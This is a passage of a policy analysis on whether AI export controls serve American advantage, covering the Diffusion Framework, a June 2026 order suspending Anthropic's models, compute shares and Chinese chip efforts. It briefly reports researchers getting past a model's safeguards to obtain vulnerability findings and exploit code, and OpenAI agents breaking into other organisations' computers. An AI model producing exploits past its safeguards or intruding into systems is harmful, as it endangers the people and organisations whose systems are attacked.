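American officials have been open about wanting a technological lead. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in certain technologies, including advanced chips. It had previously aimed to stay a couple of generations ahead. The first broad chip controls on China followed three weeks later. Brainard (2024), in *Statement from National Economic Advisor Lael Brainard on National Security Memorandum*, called American leadership in the most advanced models vital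 for national security.

The Trump administration has been blunter. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens by describing "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, whose winner will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. The administration wants America's allies to win too. Vivek Chilukuri (2025) of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, saw a tension here, pointing out that foreign governments already worry about depending on American cloud companies and that talk of dominance does not reassure them.

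These statements show that advantage was one of the aims, but not that danger was a pretext. American law combines the two. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) quotes the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which national security "requires that the United States maintain its leadership" in science and technology. An official who cites national security may therefore mean a terrorist with a virus, an American company losing its lead, or both. Outsiders can't tell which from the phrase, so they have to look at what the government does.

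### The Diffusion Framework

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, published the framework on 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office. Its announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), lists three dangers from more capable models: chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks, and human rights abuses such as mass surveillance. In it, Sullivan said the rule would keep the infrastructure for training frontier models in the United States and closely allied countries.

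The rule sorted the world into three tiers, as CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, explains.

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 others, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | No cap on what their companies could install in Tier 1 countries |
| 2 | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland, Switzerland and Yemen | About 50,000 H100 chips or their equivalent per country until the end of 2027, and more for approved companies |
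| 3 | Countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Iran, North Korea and Russia | Officials would presumptively refuse every application |

The Tier 2 allowance was worth about $1.25 billion. The rule limited computing power, so a country that bought Nvidia's newer GB300 chips could have only about 13,000. The allowance was the same for every country in the tier. If both had used all of it, Singapore would have had one H100 for every 120 people and India one for every 29,000. A flat cap makes no sense as a way of dividing a scarce good among nations, but it makes some sense if the worry is that somebody will assemble a dangerously large cluster, since such a cluster is equally dangerous in a small country.

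Small orders of up to about 1,700 chips did not count towards the cap. A Tier 2 company could also apply for a status that would let it install up to 320,000 chips by the end of 2027, more than six times its country's ordinary allowance. To qualify, it had to meet strict security standards, satisfy four federal departments and show that it was reducing its dependence on Chinese suppliers. Large American cloud companies had to keep at least half their advanced chips in the United States and three quarters in Tier 1 countries, with no more than 7 per cent in any single country outside Tier 1.

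Under the framework, companies would also need a licence to send a closed model's weights to many countries if training the model had taken at least 10^26 operations. Open-weight models were exempt, and so were closed models weaker than the best open one.

Some of these details suggest concern about danger. It makes sense not to control a closed model if anyone can download a better one, and a hospital that wants a few hundred chips is unlikely to train a frontier model. The route for approved Tier 2 companies depended largely on their conduct. Diversion, in which chips sold to one country end up serving another, was also a real problem. ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, was expected to lease 628 megawatts of data centre capacity in Malaysia by 2027, about 18 per cent of the country's projected total.

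Other details are hard to explain by danger alone. According to CSIS, the aim was to keep Tier 2 countries at least a generation behind the frontier. An Indian company with excellent security could raise its cap, but it could never get the treatment a French company got because it was French. The requirement that American companies keep half their chips at home is even harder to explain this way, because a well-guarded data centre in Norway poses no obvious threat. The rule would give Washington more legal control over the machines in a crisis, but it would also keep the industry in the United States.

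The list of countries didn't follow alliance exactly, either. Poland and the three Baltic states are in NATO and strongly support American security policy, but they were in Tier 2. Ireland, which belongs to no military alliance, was in Tier 1. CSIS infers that Washington also looked for countries whose export controls resembled its own and whose officials could enforce them. If so, the list partly reflected countries' conduct. But CSIS had to guess at this, and Polish officials could not have learned from the list what to change.

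Raj Shekhar, who works on responsible AI at India's software industry association, calls the earlier controls on China understandable and would extend them to countries that help China evade them, provided the United States has evidence. But he objects to restricting about 150 countries on suspicion. They include India, which belongs to the Quad, a security partnership with the United States, Japan and Australia. He would rather Washington offered chips in return for cooperation on AI safety. He also suggests asking for lower tariffs and less dependence on Chinese imports, so his proposal, too, would mix safety with American advantage.

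CSIS argues that even if few Tier 2 countries would have built frontier models anyway, telling a country it was never going to win is quite different from telling it "you are not allowed to try". This is close to the distinction between inequality and apartheid, although CSIS doesn't use the word "apartheid" and is concerned about American influence.

Companies would have had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration told its officials not to enforce it and promised a replacement. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) says the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The announcement also warns companies about using Huawei's chips and ends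 by promising to maintain American dominance. It does not argue that the dangers Biden's officials had named were exaggerated or that other measures would contain them.

So the United States dropped its most exclusionary AI rule without giving up the aim of staying ahead. The change helped India and Poland, and it suggests that a policy that seeks advantage can be better for excluded countries than one based on caution, if the government decides it gains more from selling to them.

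### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners, who used it to find and repair software flaws. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, recounts that Amazon's chief executive took the findings to the Treasury secretary.

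Late on 12 June, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Dario Amodei in a letter that Anthropic now needed a licence to provide either model to "any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person anywhere. News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) reports that he justified the restrictions only by citing laws on technology useful to an adversary's military intelligence. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

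Anyone who was neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident counted as foreign. An Indian engineer in San Francisco could use Fable 5 if she had permanent residence, but not if she was on a temporary work visa. The same rule applied to Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that the bypass was narrow, that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. No company knows how to make a model that can't be tricked, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted the law to set out a transparent process based on technical facts. The White House blamed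 the company. According to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, a senior official told Politico that the order was "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

Anthropic later tested the bypass on other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested could write the demonstration. Anthropic was judging its own product, but nearly 80 security executives and experts said something similar in an open letter. They wrote that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good", and that the order took the models away from defenders while adversaries were advancing. If they were right, the order did little to keep this ability from China or anyone else.

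The order was broader than the regulation it cited. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Lutnick relied on a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia, China and Venezuela, but barred Canadians and Kenyans too. It also questions whether answering a question online counts as an export at all, since users never see the model's weights or code and the Commerce Department had long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Commerce might reply that a foreign company can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. An Anthropic customer sued on 23 June. If the government's reading of the law stands, it can restrict access to any online American model by nationality.

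The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he had judged the safeguards against diversion adequate but reserved the right to change the list "at any time". By 30 June Anthropic had trained a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The government lifted the order that day, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 returned to American organisations first, while Anthropic kept negotiating about its foreign partners.

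Concern about danger explains fairly well why officials imposed the order and later lifted it. They acted on a report of a security flaw and relented eighteen days later, after a technical fix. A government trying only to widen its lead would have kept the order in place. But Lutnick announced the release as a way to "strengthen America's leadership in AI", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

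Danger does not explain who lost access. Under the order, an American criminal could still use a model that a British hospital could not. The officials may have wanted to stop everybody and used export law because it was the quickest power they had. That law mainly covers foreigners, so a government that relies on it will exclude people by nationality whether or not it means to. But the officials still favoured Americans after they had two weeks to think, since the organisations they first approved for Mythos 5 were all American.

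A quarrel between Anthropic and the administration may also have played a part. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and a senior Pentagon official had called Amodei a liar. Rasser thinks an observer could reasonably suspect personal animosity, though his argument doesn't depend on it. But the quarrel cannot be the whole explanation. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group, reportedly at the government's request.

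Rasser proposes a new agency that would review the security of frontier models under a published procedure, with measures short of a complete shutdown. This would answer most of Anthropic's objection. He also wants the United States and its allies to eventually recognise each other's reviews, which would help France and Japan much sooner than Brazil or Nigeria.

### How India and Europe reacted

The order surprised countries that thought they had just gained access. In early June, Indian media had reported that India was among a select group allowed to use Mythos Preview, the earlier version. The Wire's *Days After Reports of 'Allowing' India, US Govt Asks Anthropic to Suspend* adds that India accounted for 5.8 per cent of the use of Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, second only to the United States. Tata Consultancy Services, the country's largest software exporter, had recently partnered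 with Anthropic. Aakrit Vaish, who founded an Indian platform for investing in AI companies, said the order changed how Indians should think about sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country controls itself.

The order also blocked access for the European Union, which Anthropic had offered Mythos days earlier after weeks of negotiation. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, said that a nation dependent on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". Al Carns, a British member of parliament and former defence minister, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British hospitals were piloting. He probably exaggerated the damage, since Fable 5 had been public for only three days.

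The European Commission had already proposed a package on technological sovereignty earlier in June, and Canada had published a strategy with the same theme the week before the order. But the order gave European and Canadian governments a concrete case. Until then, an American threat to cut off a close ally had been mostly hypothetical, and people who worried about it could sound alarmist.

It also led allies to seek better terms for themselves. Chatham House reports attempts at the June meeting of the G7, the group of large industrial democracies, to negotiate a "trusted partners" scheme for access to the most advanced AI. The scheme might have prevented a repetition in Paris or Ottawa by restoring a list of favoured countries. Chatham House expects such a scheme to increase fears elsewhere of a gap in cybersecurity.

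### Britain's testing institute

The White House also asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to Britain's AI Security Institute, whose job is to find dangers, until the American government had tested them. Politico reported the request on 24 September, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

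The institute tests models before release under voluntary agreements, so the companies were free to comply with the request. Anthropic did not provide Mythos 5.1, saying it was available only to a set of American organisations. But the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. A senior American official explained the request to Politico, in a remark quoted by Mint: "Because they're American companies". The official added that Washington had treated all new frontier models this way. That claim is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account of June, in which the British institute and the American government both helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch.

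One can defend the request on safety grounds. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* reports that Washington wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models. A new model that is good at hacking may reveal unknown flaws, and it makes sense to fix them before more people, even allies, have the model. The request would also delay British access rather than deny it. But securing American systems first leaves British ones exposed for longer.

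Britain is the hardest case for the view that American controls simply follow alliance. It shares intelligence with the United States, it was in the first tier of the Diffusion Framework, and its safety institute is the best-funded public body of its kind. A government concerned only with danger would want such a partner to look for faults as early as possible. Chatham House had already argued in July that cutting off foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence everyone would need in a crisis.

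The British government played the matter down and said it was still working closely with Washington. That week the prime minister, Andy Burnham, was in New York to argue for a single set of global principles on AI, with a leading role for the British institute. President Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme".

### The four questions applied

The table applies the four questions from the history of nuclear and missile controls to these measures. It also includes one voluntary restriction, Anthropic's programme for sharing its Mythos models with organisations that defend important software.

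| Measure | Status or conduct? | Route to admission? | Are those who exclude bound too? | Do the excluded get something? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Framework | Status for countries, partly conduct for companies in Tier 2 | Companies could raise their caps, but no published steps led to Tier 1 | Partly: American companies had limits abroad but none at home | A limited supply of chips |
| June 2026 order | Status: citizenship or residence | A licence, on conditions nobody published | Not by its terms, though Americans lost access in practice | Nothing |
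| Request about the British institute | Status: a foreign government | Waiting for the American review | American officials test first | Perhaps a safer model later |
| Anthropic's Mythos programme | Mostly conduct: security and defensive use | Meeting Anthropic's security requirements, if it extends an invitation | Anthropic keeps full use of the model | Repairs to software they also use |

All three government measures use status as their first test. Anthropic's programme comes closest to a rule based on danger, and in early June the company was about to extend it to about 150 more organisations. The programme was still far from neutral, because a private company chose the members and most early members were American. But a foreign bank with good security could hope to join until the government sorted the applicants by nationality.

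The favoured group has also shrunk, from the United States and 18 other countries in January 2025 to Americans and permanent residents in June 2026. The trend may not last, since the June order was short-lived and the request to withhold models from Britain was for a delay. But these two episodes fit a preference for Americans better than a preference for allies.

### Who gains from warnings about Chinese models

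American laboratories have a commercial reason to want some of these rules. They spend huge sums on models that customers can use only through the laboratories, while Chinese companies publish cheaper models that anyone can download and run. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites an estimate by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, that by September 2026 the best open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. In July, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic, usually fierce rivals, were both warning American politicians about powerful Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI reportedly also supports a proposal in Congress to restrict China's access to AI chips.

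Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, finds the timing of the calls for a slower pace "very suspicious", because they came just as Chinese models were undercutting American prices. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, warns against letting the companies form "a safety cartel". Still, von Thun thinks many of them sincerely believe what they say about safety, and Loke thinks they are worried about both safety and their business.

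The argument from timing is stronger for some proposals than for others. In October 2024, three months before DeepSeek alarmed the American industry, Amodei was already arguing for blocking adversaries' access to chips, so his original motive cannot have been fear of DeepSeek. The joint warnings about open-weight models came much later, when competition was severe.

One way to assess the proposals is by whom they would burden. A permanent outside evaluator inside Anthropic would cost the company money and reduce its secrecy. A ban on Chinese models would cost American laboratories nothing and bring them customers, so their support for a ban is weak evidence that the danger is great, and support from people with no commercial interest in it would be better evidence.

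Open weights do pose a danger, because people already distribute altered copies of open models that no longer refuse harmful requests. This danger doesn't depend on the developer's country, since anyone can alter an open-weight model from Google or Meta in the same way. A rule based on danger would treat equally capable Chinese and American models alike. A proposal aimed only at the Chinese model would need some further reason, such as hidden flaws or Chinese government influence. American companies are also not the only ones to take precautions, as ByteDance has set up its own team to study the risks of more capable systems.

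Von Thun wants public authorities to define the risks, and he points to the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, secure them and report serious incidents. These duties apply equally to American and Chinese companies that sell in Europe. American companies and politicians have objected to the act, partly because it delays the release of new models in Europe, so at least some safety rules work against American commercial interests.

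### The evidence against the charge

The strongest evidence against the charge is that many safety advocates want the leading countries to accept limits themselves. The MIRI draft agreement would cap American training runs far below their present size. Chatham House reports that Anthropic renewed its call for a global pause in June, although Amodei has since argued against a complete stop. The Trump administration, which sorts users by nationality, rejects a pause. That puts it at odds with the people most worried about catastrophe, which would be strange if AI safety existed to preserve American advantage.

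However, the two are not entirely separate. The government justified the June order with a safety finding, which gives critics a recent example of a safety argument that served to exclude foreigners. Because their criticism is about the effect, evidence of sincerity does not answer it.

Laboratories have also delayed their own work. Anthropic says it postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, and OpenAI has paused training of its newest models after its agents broke into other organisations' computers. Delays hurt a company in a close race, so these suggest that both companies believe at least some of their own warnings. OpenAI also had a more ordinary reason to pause, since a company whose product breaks into a government website can expect lawsuits and new laws. The delays are weak evidence about exclusion, because a pause in training does not give anyone in Lagos or Jakarta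 a model they lacked.

Defenders can add that the June order deprived Americans and close allies of the same models as everyone else. This is true, but for different reasons. The order would have let Americans keep their access, but they lost it because Anthropic could not tell which users were American. Allies lost access because the order included them. So the shutdown shows that the order was clumsy, not that it was impartial. *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), from the trade monitor Global Trade Alert, classes the order as a harmful trade measure and describes its restrictions as based on nationality.

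According to press reports, Beijing has also considered limiting foreign access to Chinese models. If it does, both leading AI powers, only one of them Western, will be reserving their best systems for themselves. This would not make the American controls any fairer to India or Kenya, but it would suggest that countries guard a lead because they have one, and that a different leader might treat outsiders no better.

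### Whether "Western" is still the right word

The charge that AI safety serves Western strategic advantage assumes that the West acts together and shares the benefits. The Diffusion Framework matched that assumption only roughly. Its first tier included Japan, South Korea and Taiwan but excluded Poland, Greece and Portugal, so "the United States and its more trusted partners" would have described the tier better than "the West".

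By mid-2026 even that was too broad. France, Britain and the European Union had become customers that could lose access overnight, and their politicians were using some of the same arguments as India's. French access to Mythos, for example, depends on the US commerce secretary, just as Indian access does. All three remain much better placed than most of the Global South, since they have money, engineers, chip equipment makers and influence in Washington.

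In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. China gets no chips from the agreement, and the controls against it continue. But the two countries able to build the most advanced AI will discuss its dangers with each other, while the rest of the world waits to hear what they decide. García-Herrero and Dutta's "N-2 problem", in which every other country depends on one or both of these two, describes this division better than a line between the West and everyone else.

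The older charge of nuclear apartheid was similar. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of the Non-Proliferation Treaty together during the Cold War, and it put China among the privileged nuclear-weapon states. For AI, "American advantage" fits the record of 2025 and 2026 better than "Western advantage" does. Neither phrase would fit if Washington and Beijing agreed on limits for everyone else.

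## How much of the gap do controls cause, and can they hold it?

American controls have often favoured Americans over careful foreigners, but that does not show how much the controls matter. The critics' argument holds only if the controls cause a good part of the gap in AI and make it last. The controls clearly hold China back to some extent, but for most other countries, money and electricity have so far mattered much more.

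### Where the computing power is

In October 2026, the research institute Epoch AI used customs records to estimate, in *Geopolitics of AI*, that 72 per cent of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Other countries have the remaining 18 per cent or so. Customs records are a good guide because factories in Taiwan package almost all advanced AI chips, as 何 (2026) points out in the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*.

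The American share of new AI computing power is growing. According to Epoch AI figures published in Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter, the United States received 60 to 63 per cent each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026.

Other counts differ because they measure different things. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) adds up the performance of the AI supercomputers in its dataset. Li (2026), in *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*, reports an estimate by Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering that covers computing capacity in general. Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds* cites a count of data centres by the insurer Allianz Trade.

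| Source of the estimate | What it measures | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | AI computing power supplied since 2022 | 72% | About 10% |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, 2025 | Performance of AI supercomputers in a dataset | About 75% | 15% |
| Wu Hequan, September 2026 | Computing capacity of all kinds | 46% | 21% |
| Allianz Trade, 2026 | Number of data centres | 45% | Not given |

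The number of data centres is a poor guide to AI computing power, because a small one counts as much as a large one. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that more than 60 giant AI data centres were running or under construction in July 2026, and that only three of the largest 60 were in China. Together the giant centres had the power of about 12 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, or roughly 27 per cent of the world's AI computing power. This implies a world total of about 44 million H100-equivalents.

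The World Bank estimates that in June 2025 high-income countries had 77 per cent of the world's co-location capacity, meaning data centres that rent space to other companies, while low-income countries had less than 0.1 per cent. The gap in use is smaller than these figures suggest, because a programmer in Nairobi can rent a chip in Virginia. The World Bank also warns governments to weigh the costs before they promote data centres at home. But the location of the machines does show which countries could cut off others' access.

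### How much of China's shortage comes from controls

China has received about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number but only about 10 per cent of their computing power. The average AI chip in China is therefore about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. Epoch AI attributes this partly to export controls, which bar the best chips from China.

If controls explain the whole difference in quality, then without them China's share of computing power would have been 18 per cent, and the American share about 66 per cent instead of 72. This estimate excludes any extra chips that Chinese companies would have bought, so the true effect could be larger. But even if China's share had tripled to 30 per cent, with all other shares shrinking in proportion, the United States would still have had 56 per cent.

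*United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), an article on an investment website, cites a Goldman Sachs projection that in 2026 five large American companies would spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related projects, and the main Chinese companies about $102 billion. That ratio of 7.5 to 1 is very close to the ratio in computing power, so spending could explain nearly all of the gap. However, this compares one year's spending with more than four years of chips, and Chinese companies might well have spent more if they could have bought what they wanted.

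The Chinese government has also limited its own companies' supply of AI chips. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites a Reuters report that regulators told new data centre projects with state funding to use only domestic AI chips. American controls presumably encouraged this policy, since a government has less reason to avoid a supplier it trusts. So one cannot neatly separate the American and Chinese causes of China's shortage.

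### Would the cap have bound Kenya, Brazil or India?

The national cap in the Diffusion Framework is a useful test of how much controls affect countries outside the rivalry. It would have limited each country it covered to about 50,000 H100s until the end of 2027. The cap never took effect, so it caused none of the present gap, but it might have caused some later.

The Indian government said in early 2026 that its national AI programme offered about 38,000 chips of several kinds. The figures for Brazil and Kenya are rough guesses based on World Bank data. Middle-income countries other than China and India have 15 per cent of the world's economic output, but only 1 per cent of the capacity of the world's 500 leading supercomputers. If they also had 1 per cent of the world's AI computing power, that would equal about 440,000 H100s. Brazil produces about an eighth of this group's output and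 Kenya less than a hundredth, and the table assumes that each has the same share of the group's chips.

| Country | Rough stock in 2026, in H100s | Share of the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 3,500 | 7% |
| India, national programme only | At most 38,000 | At most 76% |
| Brazil | 55,000 | 110% |

The figures for Kenya and Brazil could easily be several times too high or too low, and the cap would have counted only new chips. Even so, the cap would almost certainly not have limited Kenya. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If Kenya's stock grew that fast, it would reach about 14,000 by the end of 2027, far below the cap. Brazil might have reached its cap before then.

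The cap would have affected India most, but unevenly. Microsoft and Google's investments of more than $30 billion there were many times the $1.25 billion that the capped chips would have cost. But the framework set a separate limit for large American cloud companies, so they could have kept building in India after Indian companies had used up the national allowance. India would have had plenty of computing power but owned less of it, which is close to what many Indian critics fear.

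The cap was also tiny by frontier standards. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped TPUs, the AI chips Google designs, equivalent to 2 million H100s. At that rate, it would have supplied a country's whole allowance in a little over two days. A country could therefore have run hospitals and universities under the cap, but its companies could not have competed with the leading laboratories.

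### The rules that did apply

The licensing rules that took effect covered far fewer countries. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) lists the countries that needed licences for advanced chips from November 2023. Kenya, Brazil and India were not among them, so most of their companies could buy chips without one. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) puts the number of countries that needed licences at about 40 just before the rules changed in November 2026.

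Some very poor countries were on the list, however. American officials would normally refuse applications from countries under an arms embargo, including the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Haiti and South Sudan. Of the rules in force, this one best supports the charge of apartheid in the poorest countries, because a university in Kinshasa has no say over the wars that led to the embargo. But only about a fifth of Congolese people have electricity, so few universities there would get as far as applying for a licence.

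### Money, electricity and skills

Kenya could have filled its cap only at great expense. Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026) notes that AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each. The $1.25 billion for 50,000 H100s is about 1 per cent of what Kenya produces in a year, and the buildings, cooling and networks would cost extra. The machines would draw about 70 megawatts, or 3 per cent of the country's peak demand. The project would be possible, but it would need a lender and enough customers to repay the loan.

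Those customers depend on engineers who can keep a cluster running and programmers who know how to use it, and both can usually earn more abroad. A lack of chips worsens the skills shortage, because researchers who have only a laptop cannot practise on large models. Critics can therefore reply that a restriction that seems harmless today could reduce the number of people able to use the chips later. But Kenya was already going without the chips for lack of money before any restriction applied.

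Electricity is a bigger constraint for the United States than for China. Heffernan cites an estimate by the bank Morgan Stanley that American data centres will be short of about 49 gigawatts by 2028, while China added more than eight times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2025. China also has plenty of engineers, but Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* calls the lack of a domestic source of computing power the country's fundamental constraint. Because China has the electricity and the engineers, it is the best test of what chip controls can do by themselves.

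### From chips to rented machines

The October 2022 controls limited the performance of chips sold to China. Nvidia designed weaker chips to comply, and in October 2023 Washington rewrote the limits. It dropped the speed at which chips exchange data as a criterion and added a limit on performance for a given chip area, to prevent buyers from combining many small chips to match a banned one. The new rules also covered foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described the target as chips "critical for military advantage".

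In December 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* again tightened the rules on chips and chipmaking equipment. In 2025 the US government stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market, but allowed them again within months. Soon afterwards, the Chinese government told its companies to avoid the H20.

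Chinese companies could get around the controls by smuggling chips or renting them abroad. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compares Chinese and Malaysian trade records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. Ordinary differences in record-keeping could explain part of this. Even if the whole difference, about $3.2 billion, were spent on H100s at $25,000 each, it would buy 128,000. That is about 3 per cent of the 4.4 million H100-equivalents China would have if it held a tenth of the world total.

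Renting was probably more important, and it was mostly legal. In January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance was among the largest customers of several American cloud companies. He also said that Malaysia had been building about three gigawatts of data centre capacity over a few years, as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and that much of it served Chinese companies.

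### The rule of November 2026

A new American rule to close this route took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad that provides large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. The threshold is low, at about 750 H100s according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. According to *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the American law firm WilmerHale, the rule applies even to data centres run by American companies, and operators cannot avoid it by splitting the work between linked sites. Operators already serving Chinese customers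 had 90 days to get a licence. The main exception is for systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops and social media.

The rule also requires licences for sending advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because officials see a high risk that the chips will end up with banned users. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if their suppliers report to BIS every month. A Brazilian bank now needs a licence for a chip that an American bank in São Paulo can install without one. The risk of diversion may be real, but the requirement applies even to Brazilian companies with perfect records. The rule is a better example for the critics than the old cap because it is in force.

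The rule might not last, because a court or a later official could undo it. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, and it had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access. Congress has not passed the bill, so WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the power to impose every part of the rule. BIS also announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed it to write the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government.

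At the same time, Washington relaxed one kind of control. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rule formally ended the Diffusion Framework, including its restrictions on exporting model weights.

### Delays at Zhipu and Moonshot

The first reports suggest that pressure on Chinese developers is having an effect. Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026. People familiar with the company told Reuters that the model was behind schedule and that the new rule could delay its release until early 2027 or later. In the meantime, Zhipu released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, and claimed that a new design let it match models about three or four times its size.

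Moonshot depends more on foreign data centres. It released major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. According to The Business Times, a person familiar with its operations said that the usual six months between releases could grow to a year or more if the company lost all its overseas computing power, and that the next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until about mid-2027. Moonshot has looked for capacity in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors.

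These are forecasts from anonymous sources, and the rule was only a week old when Reuters published them. The rule can hardly explain why Zhipu was already behind schedule in November. One source gave another reason, that American companies had become better at preventing distillation.

Anthropic said in September that it had found nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation, and attributed them to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. American companies look for suspicious patterns of use and hide the reasoning a model produces before its answer, which is especially useful for training. Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance and credits changes in the model's design. Reuters' source says Moonshot has begun to distil models from Google and Meta instead. If so, safeguards at two companies mainly shift distillation to other companies'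 models, unless those companies adopt them too.

Limits on distillation and limits on renting computing power in data centres affect different stages of model development. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution makes this distinction in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). (SI is the American government's new abbreviation for AI.) Pretraining gives a model its basic abilities and takes enormous computing power, so the rental limits could delay entirely new models. Post-training improves a model at particular tasks, often with examples from other models, so the distillation limits slow the smaller updates between new models. Chan expects the distillation limits to have an effect sooner.

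A company may decide, without any order from Washington, not to let competitors copy its model through distillation, and it would probably treat an American competitor the same way. Critics of controls can object to the result, but these private limits are weaker evidence than government controls that states reserve the technology for themselves.

### Huawei's substitute chips

China's alternative to buying restricted chips is to make its own, and Huawei has made the most progress. Its Ascend 950 is about half as powerful as Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022, according to Center for a New American Security estimates cited by Heffernan. Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind Nvidia until at least 2030.

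The deeper problem is manufacturing. The same estimates put the share of usable chips on the relevant production line at SMIC, Huawei's manufacturer, at 26 per cent in September 2026, compared with 90 per cent at Taiwan's TSMC. China also lacks enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. Huawei can partly compensate by connecting more chips. This uses more electricity, which China has to spare, but chip production still limits how many Huawei can connect.

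Training on Huawei's chips has been difficult. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) reports that DeepSeek delayed a model in August 2025 after failing to train it on Huawei hardware. More than a year later, DeepSeek and Zhipu were working with Huawei to build better systems, and DeepSeek was rewriting software it had built for Nvidia's chips.

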